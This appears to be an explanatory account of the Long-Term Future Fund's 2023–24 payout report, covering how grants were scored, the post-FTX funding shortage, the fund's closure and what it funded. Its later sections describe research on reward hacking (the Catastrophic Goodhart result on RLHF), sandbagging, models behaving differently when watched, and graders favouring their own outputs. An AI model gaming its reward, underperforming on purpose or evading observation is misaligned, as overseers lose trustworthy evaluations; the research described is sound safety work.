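# The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024

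## The fund, its report and how grants were chosen

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to people trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. It was one of four funds that EA Funds ran. The other three paid for work on global development, animal welfare and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. The LTFF's name comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

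The fund opened in 2017, when few others gave money for AI safety, and closed in August 2026. Its remit was broad, but for some years it had focused mostly on AI risk, with some biosecurity and a few other things, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). It preferred early-stage projects to established organisations, and a large share of its grantees were individuals. Anyone could apply at any time, without an introduction. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021 until 2023, called it the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker. She thought this openness had brought in good applications that other funders never saw. Both applications and grants grew, from 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1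 million in the year to March 2023.

### The report

A payout report is a fund's public account of the grants it made in a period and some of its reasons for making them. This one covers the eleven months from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2024. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who had by then joined EA Funds full-time, was the primary author and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 June 2024. Caleb Parikh, the fund's chair, and seven other managers share the byline.

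Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that they recommended $6,290,550 in funding and that $5,363,105 was paid out across 141 grants, an average of about $38,000 per grant. The managers approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. Excluding the 153 desk rejections (applications refused without a full evaluation), the approval rate was 23.7%.

The report's payment figures are lower than its approval figures by 18 grants and about $927,000, and the report does not explain the difference. Some of the money may not yet have been paid, since each recommendation had to pass a legal check before payment. The report's table also includes eleven grants dated April 2024, after the period had ended.

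The fund's previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covered sixteen months in which the fund paid out $12.16 million over 327 grants and accepted 50.0% of the applications that got past desk rejection. Monthly spending fell from roughly $760,000 to roughly $490,000 between the two reports, and the acceptance rate halved. A higher bar for funding explains part of this, and a change in who applied may explain some of the rest, but the totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

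After the totals, the report has write-ups of seven "highlighted" grants, a page of news about the fund, a list of other things its managers had written, and a long table with the name, amount, purpose and date of the remaining public grants. Zhang wrote all seven write-ups, and the manager responsible for each grant reviewed the text. EA Funds also keeps a copy on its own site, *May 2023 to March 2024*, but it is less complete than the Forum version, with only six write-ups and a link to the grants database in place of the table.

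Even the full record omits some information. Twenty-five grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to leave out their names. Another thirteen asked it to publish nothing about their grants, which totaled $529,819, nearly a tenth of everything the fund paid out.

The report explains only seven of its 141 grants, and earlier LTFF reports explained more. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports when applications began to overwhelm the managers, and had also dropped the rule that every grant must be public. She described this as a trade-off between adding to what the community knows and making more good grants. She preferred making more good grants, but acknowledged that there was room to disagree. The 2024 report partly returns to the aim of adding to the community's knowledge.

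### From application to payment

In the fund's early years, its managers chose grants together. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) said it made its April 2019 decisions through a mix of independent voting and "consensus discussion", in a round with a closing date. Joint decisions became hard to keep up after Bergal, as chair, introduced rolling applications.

By the period of the report the procedure was more mechanical. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, in which Zhang and Parikh set it out:

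1. The fund assigns each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighs its likely benefits, its drawbacks and its cost.
2. The principal investigator gives it a score between -5 and +5.
3. Other managers may then add scores of their own.
4. If the average is above the funding bar, the fund approves the grant.

The bar had stood between 2.0 and 2.5 in the past. In August 2023 it was 2.9, because money was short.

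In an invented example, a recent graduate asks for $30,000 to spend six months testing whether language models behave differently when they can tell that someone is watching. The principal investigator likes the idea and gives it +4. A second manager gives it +3, and a third, who doubts that the applicant can finish the work alone, gives it +1. The average is about 2.67, so the proposal would be funded in June 2023, when the bar was 2.5, but not in August, when it was 2.9.

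A small change in the scoring would have mattered just as much. If the third manager had given +2, the average would have been 3.0 and the application would have passed in both months. If the third manager had not scored it, the average would have been 3.5.

That sensitivity matters more because so few people usually evaluated each application. Bergal wrote in 2023 that, by default, one manager evaluated most applications and the chair gave them a second look. The "average score" in such a case probably combined very few scores. Most managers had other jobs and spent between three and ten hours a week on the fund, perhaps less towards the end of her time there. She thought the culture had drifted from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and she did not think a group of part-timers was a good structure for handling so many applications.

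According to EA Funds, part of the fund's thesis was that the best judges of a research proposal, for example, are people who spend most of their week doing research, and that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work. Using part-time grantmakers gave the fund this expertise but left less time for grantmaking and discussion.

The managers' scores mostly reflected how likely an application was to reach the funding threshold, rather than its expected cost-effectiveness. Once a proposal was clearly well above or well below the threshold, the managers stopped being careful about the number. The Long-Term Future Fund said that scores lack precision except close to the threshold. A +4 is therefore not twice as good as a +2, and ranking the fund's best grants by score would be a mistake. The procedure only needed the scores to sort applications into yes and no, and they were good enough for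 that.

The bar for funding also changed during the eleven months, peaking around September 2023 and later returning to about its early 2023 level. So the 141 grants did not all clear the same bar, and the table does not record how high it was for each one.

Approval was only a recommendation, because the fund was not a legal person and could not pay anyone. During the period its legal host was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that hosted several effective altruist projects. In November 2023 the trustees decided to spin out all of them (EV UK, 2023). EA Funds went to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had founded it in 2017, under a merger set for 1 July 2025 (Parikh, Robinson and Howie, 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*). Under both hosts, staff outside the fund checked each recommendation for legal and other problems before payment.

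### What one more dollar buys

Suppose a fund has made three grants of $40,000 each, worth 10, 4 and 1 on some scale of usefulness. The fund already had the money for all three, so a further $40,000 donation pays for the fourth application on the list, which it would otherwise have turned down and which may be worth 0.9. A donor who has read about the first three grants may expect the donation to buy 5 units of good, their average, or even 10 if the write-ups focus on the best one.

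This fourth application is the marginal grant. It matters most to someone deciding whether to give, because the fund would make the best and average grants without their donation. Those grants are still worth reading about as evidence of the judgement of the people in charge, but they are a poor guide to what the next donation will do.

The funding bar and the marginal grant are two sides of the same thing. Rank all the applications by score, pay for them from the top, and the bar is the score at which the money runs out. This is how Parikh constructed the examples for the August post. He ranked six months of real applications, added up their costs from the top down, and grouped them by how much the fund would have to raise in order to reach them. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang blended these into fictional ones, to protect the applicants. The Long-Term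 Future Fund gave these examples among others:

| Money raised for six months | Funding bar | A fictional grant that this money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | Four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution, $40,000 |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Six-month fellowship to advise a US think tank on a new existential risk division, $50,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Translation of a blog series about AI and the future into Spanish, $15,000 |
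| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations, $58,000 |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers do not think especially important, $2,000 |

The scores were imprecise away from the bar, so a single row shouldn't be given much weight, but the general pattern is clear enough. People with strong records doing work close to the fund's purpose are at the top, and things that would be nice to fund are at the bottom.

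By November the managers had a better idea of their budget and could be more specific, and the Long-Term Future Fund then published *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*. In it, Parikh described ten applications that had just missed being funded, each a fictional version of one to three real ones. A software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. A former academic wanted $25,000 to study how Australia would cope after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. A British fellow at a Washington think tank needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, because most of the relevant national security jobs require a green card. The largest request was $130,000 for a year of independent research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

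These projects do not look bad, and Parikh did not think they were. When a reader suggested also listing some grants from just above the bar, the reply was that they would look much the same, because quality no longer dropped sharply around the bar as it had in the past. *The grant decision boundary*, a later Long-Term Future Fund list of the same kind, describes extra money as paying for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. If that is right, a modest extra donation in late 2023 paid for projects about as good as the weakest ones the fund was already supporting. Parikh advised donors to give more to the fund if they thought the ten projects were better than their next best option, and less if they thought them worse.

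He also warned that the ten were among the most promising of the recent refusals, so they were not typical of rejected applications. By June 2024 the fund's bar had fallen slightly, and Zhang told donors that the same list now described applications the fund would narrowly accept.

The payout report includes write-ups of seven grants. Zhang and colleagues hoped these would inform donors' decisions, but added in a footnote that they were probably "unrepresentative of our average grant, and certainly of our marginal grant". Zhang had picked them because they were interesting and showed the range of the fund's work. The other 134 grants get at most a line or two each, so the most detailed public reasoning covers grants that a new donation was unlikely to resemble.

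### Who produced the evidence

Most of the information about this period comes from people with a stake in it. The fundraising record is largely the managers' appeals for money and the published grants of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the area and a long-standing donor to the LTFF. The managers compiled the list of grants, but applicants wrote most of the short descriptions in it, usually before they had done the work. Grantees also wrote the papers that followed, but this is less of a concern because other researchers can check them. The reasons given for the seven highlighted grants are Zhang's account of what several managers thought.

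The main outside review of the fund is *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities and advises them on where to give. Its researchers assessed whether they could rely on the fund's choices when recommending it to donors. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and finished before the fund had made the last three months of grants in the payout report.

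## The shortage of money after the FTX collapse

In 2022 the LTFF was much smaller than the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By September it had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). That was more than seventeen times what the LTFF awarded in a year.

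The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, according to The Scientist's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse brought the LTFF more applications. It also made each decision harder, because applicants had fewer other places to go and a refusal mattered more. At least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. But applications had started rising earlier. Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Because the collapse came after the first ten months of 2022, it can explain little of the first increase but perhaps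 much of the second.

### Why the LTFF itself ran short

Zhang and colleagues never name FTX in the payout report. They write that the funding bar rose at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term projects overall, and rose again several times because of "liquidity issues" within the LTFF. The overall shortage was almost certainly due to FTX's collapse. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, had named FTX in the previous report, where he wondered whether the fund should pay grantees less to cope better with funding shocks.

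The first rise in the LTFF's bar could have happened even if the fund itself had plenty of money. Zhang (2023) writes in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that in 2021 and 2022 the managers had tried to keep roughly the same standard as other longtermist funders, particularly Open Philanthropy. When the Future Fund disappeared, money became scarcer for the whole field, which would have raised that shared standard.

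The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money by the summer of 2023. Bergal and colleagues reported reserves of about $993,000 on 3 July, after the fund had spent about $1 million a month in the spring. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that had met the bar for funding.

Donations had been falling for a year. In an appeal posted under Zhang's forum name, Linch (2023), Zhang and Parikh blamed this mostly on the FTX crash, which had also left other longtermist organisations looking for money, and partly on poor returns from technology shares and cryptocurrency. Parikh also admitted to having spent little time on donors. He estimated that EA Funds spent about a hundred times as much time evaluating grants as raising money. One reader of the appeal would have given $300,000 to $400,000 if not for a worry that safety funding speeds up AI.

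Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 according to the appeal, or about 45% according to the previous payout report. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving fixed grants. Instead, for six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million.

The stated purpose was to make the LTFF more independent of Open Philanthropy. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the LTFF's British host and regularly advised Parikh. After the Future Fund closed, Parikh and Open Philanthropy both wanted a visibly separate funder, so that small projects would depend less on one source of money and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal was to step down as chair, and Parikh would report to a different board member.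 Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy and was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the LTFF.

The match also changed the effect of a donation. Previously, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra $1,000 from the public by giving $1,000 less, so the donor would in effect have paid for Open Philanthropy's other projects. Under the match, a $1,000 donation brought the LTFF $3,000.

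The match may not have been a cut in Open Philanthropy's support. The LTFF received $7.4 million in donations in 2022, so if Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of that, it gave about $3 million that year. It was now offering up to $3.5 million for six months. But the LTFF would only get this money if the public gave too, so every $1,000 the public didn't give now cost the fund $3,000 in total, and public donations were weak.

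### The fund's sum for six months

The Linch appeal includes the calculation behind the request for money:

1. The fund wanted to spend $1 million a month, or $6 million. This was Bergal's estimate, based on funding gaps across the field and the bar in force since November 2022.
2. Its share of EA Funds' running costs added $200,000, for a total of $6.2 million.
3. Parikh expected about $700,000 from individual donors if past trends continued.
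4. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million to this, for $2.1 million in all.
5. That left a gap of $4.1 million.

The fund needed about $2 million from donors on top of the $700,000 it expected. After step 4, Open Philanthropy had $2.1 million left to give in matching funds, and another $1.05 million from the public would use it up. Together these would bring in $3.15 million, and donors would have to cover the last $950,000 of the gap without matching. Dividing the whole gap by three gives only about $1.37 million because it ignores the limit on the match.

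In its August announcement, EA Funds had made the gap look easier to fill. It put the gap at $3.84 million, excluding running costs, and wrote that another $1.27 million in donations could fill it. That would have required nearly $4 million from Open Philanthropy, more than the limit stated in the same announcement.

### What the money decided

The bar moved as follows:

| Period | Funding bar |
|---|---|
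| Before November 2022 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 |
| August 2023 | 2.9 |
| Around September 2023 | Peak, with no published figure |
| By June 2024 | About the early 2023 level, so about 2.5 |

Many applications sat close to the bar, so a change of half a point on the scale from -5 to +5 affected many of them. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Zhang described a typical application near the line, in which a recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research and shows some ability and commitment, but the managers do not find the proposal compelling. The median application of this kind would have narrowly passed with a bar of 2.0 and narrowly failed with a bar of 2.5.

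Three more of the fictional grants that the Long-Term Future Fund published in August 2023 show what it could support at different budgets. With $1 million for six months, the fund could pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. With $5 million, it could also give a recent master's graduate $75,000 to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months. It would fund the third grant only with $7.5 million. That grant would give $85,000 to a computer science PhD graduate who wanted to try a different kind of research, after earlier funding to learn about machine learning safety had led to no substantial results.

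In August the fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, enough to fund the physics student. By 13 September donors had given or credibly promised about $1.1 million, already more than Parikh had expected in six months. The match turned this into $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month for six months. According to the updated Linch appeal, that would pay for everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier. This gave the master's graduate an even chance of funding and the computer scientist no chance.

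Zhang no longer considered the fund "very funding constrained" for the six months, though it could still make good use of more money. By November, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, donors had given $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to claim the whole match, and by 21 December they had given the full amount. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with the same offer, had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then.

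A full match would give the LTFF $5.25 million, including the donations being matched. This was about $950,000 less than the $6.2 million it wanted, not counting any donations beyond the match.

### Was $100 in September worth $140 in December?

A reader of the Linch appeal asked how urgent the need was. Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, when the match would have ended. He said these were mostly gut impressions.

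Most of the $350 figure comes from the match. A $100 donation in September brought the fund $300, so Parikh was treating $300 in September as roughly equal to $350 six months later. The $140 figure is more striking because both donations would have been matched, so the difference came only from waiting. Parikh reasoned that the fund had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and that donations would probably rise in December, when people traditionally give.

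Zhang gave an even steeper figure for the case where the fund had made no appeal until November, saying that an extra $10,000 in September would then have been better than $20,000 in December. But the appeal might bring in the missing money, and Zhang was unsure what figure to give once it was public.

Some readers found Parikh's guess hard to believe. They argued that a return of 40% in three months is 160% a year even without compounding, and that at that rate regular donors ought to give earlier or take out loans. If the fund expected $3 million to $6 million by the end of the year, they thought, it could surely borrow $300,000 against that money. One reader offered to donate immediately if EA Funds would pass 120% of the amount to its Animal Welfare Fund in December, an arrangement close to a loan.

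Zhang welcomed the offer but saw a problem with relying on the December forecast. Anyone who expected donors to give millions by the end of the year should also expect them to respond to the appeal. If they did not respond, the forecast was probably wrong, and the fund would have borrowed against donations that would not arrive.

A reader then asked whether any applicant would prefer $10,000 immediately to $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that the extra money would pay for additional grants rather than go to the same people. He added that, if Parikh was right, the marginal grants available at the time were about 40% better per dollar than those the fund would make a few months later.

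The reader objected that most of these grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so the fund could pay half now and the rest when the large donors arrived. The reader conceded that paying in instalments would be awkward, but would rather support 14 researchers that way than 10 with all their money up front. Zhang answered that a twelve-month grant was already hard on an independent researcher, and that with only three months of money, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies.

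Zhang also described the choice differently, as one between $100,000 that the fund knew about and $140,000 that a donor might be thinking of giving later. The reader agreed that anyone would prefer the $100,000, but said Parikh had answered a different question. The reader seems right, because preferring certain money to uncertain money is no evidence that grants in September were 40% better than grants in December.

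Later events are consistent with a real but brief emergency. Donations rose and the funding bar fell, as Parikh had expected. Zhang thought the worst was over by 13 September, so a premium as large as 40% probably did not last long. Nobody has published a comparison of the two sets of grants that could test the figure.

### Fewer grants of the same size

The payout report and its predecessor allow a rough before-and-after comparison:

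| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |

The fund's spending fell because it made fewer grants, while the average grant hardly changed. The acceptance rate did not fall because of a surge in applications. The 825 applications in the later report come to 75 a month, more than in 2022 but fewer than in early 2023. Desk rejections fell from about 25% of applications to about 19%, so the additional rejections came after a full evaluation, where a higher bar for funding would have its effect.

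The fall in acceptance rates does not measure the effect of the money shortage alone. The earlier period already included about six months at the higher bar of 2.5, so comparing the two periods understates the effect of the higher bar. Zhang and Parikh also thought the applicants had improved, which should have raised the acceptance rate. And the managers became stricter about mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts) for a reason unrelated to the LTFF's finances. Zhang and colleagues explain that other funders and employers now supported this work, and that they wanted to encourage other kinds of safety research.

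The gap between the $488,000 the fund paid each month and its $1 million target is also weak evidence of a shortage, because the target was an estimate of how much the fund could spend well, and the fund had not paid out that much even in the earlier, richer period. The managers did recommend more than the fund paid, about $572,000 a month. But the reserves in July 2023 and the full match add up to more than $6.2 million, which is more than the fund paid out in all eleven months. Some of the matched money may have come too late to spend, and the managers may have kept some back, but the totals could also mean that something besides a lack of money was slowing the fund down.

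The managers' time is the most likely candidate. In September 2023 the median wait for an answer was about a month and the average about two, according to Zhang, while the website still promised a reply within eight weeks. One critic concluded that the fund was failing at the basics. A manager called this unfair because the volume of grants had grown about fivefold in a year or two. The shortage of money made the delays worse. Managers held on to applications that had cleared the old bar but not the new one, tried to find other funders for them, and spent longer on close decisions because they were choosing between better projects.

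Open Philanthropy had far more money but could not simply take over these applications. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who also worked on the LTFF estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Only one person there worked full-time on grants for technical AI safety. Good projects went unfunded partly because Open Philanthropy had too few people to evaluate them.

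### The closure in 2026

The LTFF closed in August 2026 for reasons other than lack of money. Writing for himself in the closing announcement, Parikh said that other funders had set up large programmes for the kinds of grants the LTFF used to make. New funders wanted to know how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The managers thought they could do more good with their time elsewhere.

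Parikh also found the legal issues tiring. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host. He noticed that he was choosing which grants to consider partly by what the host could handle. He thought the host's caution was reasonable, but he no longer wanted to work under it.

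The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team, because they thought the fund's track record depended on the judgement of particular people. They split the remaining balance. They would oversee the granting of up to three-quarters of it, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka had recently started. The rest would seed the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on the same day under Lowe Lundin. EA Funds put that seed grant at about $1 million. If that was a quarter of the balance, the LTFF closed with around $4 million, about four times its reserves in July 2023.

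Lightcone Commons lets several donors share the work of evaluating projects. Evaluators rank them, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much. Donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $40,000 project, a donor with $3 million to give would pay $30,000 and a donor with $1 million would pay $10,000. The first round was meant to distribute $15 million to $25 million, while the LTFF had granted just under $35 million in total since it began, according to EA Funds.

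The LTFF had too little money in 2023, but the Transformative AI Fund expects there to be more than the field can use. In its launch announcement, EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away, with much of the early spending going to AI. Only organisations that can hire people and run projects could use that much money, and the field has too few of them. It has many courses and fellowships for training researchers, but far less support for people starting organisations. A potential founder has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and EA Funds argues that quick, reliable early funding would persuade more people to start one.

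This forecast is about money that has mostly not arrived, and the people making it are using it to raise funds. Raising money now is consistent with the forecast, because organisations take time to build and must exist before anyone can give them large sums. EA Funds writes that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The new fund plans to keep most of its grants below $150,000, and it was already asking donors for several times its first $1 million.

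## Who received the money, and what research came of it

Of the 141 grants, 122 appear in the report's table, six appear only among the highlighted write-ups, and the fund did not describe the other 13. The 128 published grants total $4,949,492. The median is $30,000, and the three largest account for 15% of the money.

| Type | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 64 | $2,724,749 | 55% |
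| Upskilling and degrees in AI safety | 20 | $643,926 | 13% |
| AI safety field-building | 11 | $816,495 | 16% |
| AI governance | 12 | $214,690 | 4% |
| Work outside AI | 16 | $486,412 | 10% |
| Unclear | 5 | $63,220 | 1% |

Some grants could fit in more than one category, so sorting them took judgement. Palisade Research, a new organisation, got $98,000 to study how AI systems could be used for attacks. This counts here as research, but Palisade planned to turn the work into demonstrations for US policymakers. Counting the grant as governance instead would raise the governance total by nearly half.

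The published and unpublished grants add up to about $116,000 more than the fund says it paid. The 25 anonymous grants come to $1,008,613, although Zhang and colleagues put them at $790,251. Both gaps could exist because the table lists full awards while the totals count only money already sent, but the report does not say so.

Award dates are a poor guide to cash flow. The table's low total for September 2023, $164,890, may reflect the funding shortage, since the funding bar peaked that month, but February 2024 was almost as low at $184,270, and March reached $1,118,897. The eleven grants dated April add $501,857, and the grant count reaches 141 only if they are included.

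### Researchers, students and organisers

Most of the research money went to individuals. The largest grant to a named person was $200,000 to John Wentworth for a year's work on natural abstractions, the concepts that very different minds might all arrive at when learning about the same world. He planned to test the theory in practice by building products.

Wentworth's grant was unusually large. A more typical research grant was a few months' stipend for a graduate of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Sixteen grants, totalling $476,726, paid for projects that people started or continued through MATS. Yoav Tzfati got $62,150 for four months of testing whether debate between AI systems helps a weaker judge reach the right answer. Teunis van der Weij got $30,458 to study sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could.

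Upskilling grants paid people to learn. Philip Quirke received $61,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety, and was expected to produce a paper and some software. Eight of the twenty upskilling grants were for less than $10,000 each, and together they totaled less than Quirke's. One person got $500 for a laptop, and another got $7,971 to work through an introductory alignment course and summarize it. Five grants paid for university degrees and made up 44% of the upskilling money, including $115,000 for an anonymous student's master's at New York University.

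Field-building grants were larger, at about $74,000 on average, because many of them paid for staff. Apart Research received $272,800 for salaries and running costs. It holds short research sprints where people try out a safety project, and offers fellowships to some who want to continue. PIBBSS received $103,822 for a fellowship and other programmes on parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. WhiteBox Research received $61,460 to pilot a training course in Manila, with about two full-time-equivalent staff for nine months.

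Outside AI, the fund made eight biosecurity grants totaling about $166,000. It spent $225,000 on three grants connected with the rationality community, mostly to pay a coordinator for meetups around the world.

### Why so much interpretability?

About thirty of the published grants, worth roughly $1.5 million, involve interpretability, most of it mechanistic. That is about 30% of the published money.

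The report does not explain why the share was so large, but the grant descriptions suggest it was partly because newcomers could start on this work without joining a laboratory. Problems, tools and mentors were already available, which would lead to many plausible applications for six-month stipends. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, had published a list of 200 open problems, and one grantee's stated goal was to solve one of them. Nanda also supervised some of the grantees, and other grants paid for free software that made such projects easier.

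The fund raised its bar for these grants because the same advances had led other funders and employers to support the work. Zhang and colleagues gave LTFF grantees some of the credit for those advances.

They called the change mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about the research. The funding continued, and the table lists at least nine more interpretability grants from January 2024 on, worth about $618,000 in total. One of them, $275,000 for an anonymous research platform, is the largest published grant of all. Another was $100,000 for Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training.

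### The scarcity of policy grants

A reader noticed that nearly everything in the report was technical and asked why the fund did not support more policy, governance and advocacy. The fund replied that it received few such applications. It said policy already had many good organisations that could take on junior people, while technical safety had only a handful. In its view, many applicants were therefore better off getting a job than living on a grant. The managers also referred some policy applications to other funders.

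The reply's second reason was that the fund's association with effective altruism made policy grants hard to publicise. The table offers some support for this, since five of the twelve governance grants are anonymous, compared with about one in six of the others. Some of the 13 unpublished grants may also be for policy. But even if all of them were, governance would make up only about 14% of the money, so secrecy cannot explain most of the gap.

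The shortage of applications may partly reflect the fund's reputation, since people apply where they expect to succeed. EA Funds has made its interest in AI governance clearer with the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, by naming governance alongside technical safety as the primary focus.

### Kwa and Thomas on errors in rewards

The table has no column for results, so finding out what a grant produced means looking for the grantee's later work. Two cases can be followed in some detail, but both are cases where a paper exists, so they don't show how the other 61 research grants turned out.

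In October 2023 the fund gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for a study of Goodhart effects. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The study led to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper written with Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI. The paper acknowledges the fund's support. The grants paid for work that Kwa and Thomas had already done, so they cannot have caused the original study, though they may have helped turn it into a paper.

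The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The reward model makes mistakes. If V is how good an answer really is and X is the error, the reward is

U = V + X.

Developers worry that the model will find answers with a large X instead of a large V. They therefore penalise it for moving too far from the original model, usually measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

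KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same, and large when P often produces things that Q almost never does. Training then adjusts the policy π, or way of choosing answers, to maximise E[U(π)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Whether this works depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential: for every a > 0, e^(ax)·Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a policy π with

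E[U(π)] > M and KL(π‖π₀) < ε.

The proof uses a new policy that moves a little probability onto answers with enormous rewards. Suppose this policy gives answers with rewards above some threshold t a total probability of 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. If the original model produced such answers with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000, so the same gain requires almost no divergence when t is large. With a light tail, such as e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 at both thresholds.

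If true quality, V, is light-tailed, it can hardly rise while the policy stays this close to the original model. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers are no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They also proved a more hopeful result. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

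Whether the errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed also matters when a developer uses no KL penalty and simply keeps the answers whose reward is at least t. With independent errors and some further conditions on the tails, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows if the errors are heavy-tailed, so the benefit of selection disappears, whereas E[V | U ≥ t] tends to infinity if the errors are light-tailed enough.

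Whether the errors are independent of V matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. But because only middling answers can have large errors, almost all extreme rewards come from them, and selecting for high reward again yields an average V of zero.

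To see which case applied in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot for random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

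So the catastrophe was not an immediate danger for these models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and ordinary training may not find them. Capping the reward would rule them out but could create other problems. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

The paper undermines the idea that the KL penalty alone explains why this kind of training works. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, optimizing too hard against a reward model made answers worse. If errors are light-tailed, as these tests suggest, the most likely explanation for this is that the errors are not independent of quality, so the optimistic theorem, which assumes independence, would not apply.

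### Panickssery on models that favour their own text

Arjun Panickssery's grant has a weaker link to a published result. In March 2024 the fund awarded him $34,100 for a four-month MATS extension to study the safety implications of language models recognising their own writing. A paper on this subject, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), appeared on 15 April. The acknowledgements in its first version list several funders, including Open Philanthropy, but not the LTFF. The topic, the date and Panickssery's MATS affiliation all fit the grant, but the paper came out within weeks of the award and must already have been mostly finished, so the grant probably paid for later work.

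The question matters because developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. A grader that favours its own work would distort the results, and could pass its faults on to models trained with its grades.

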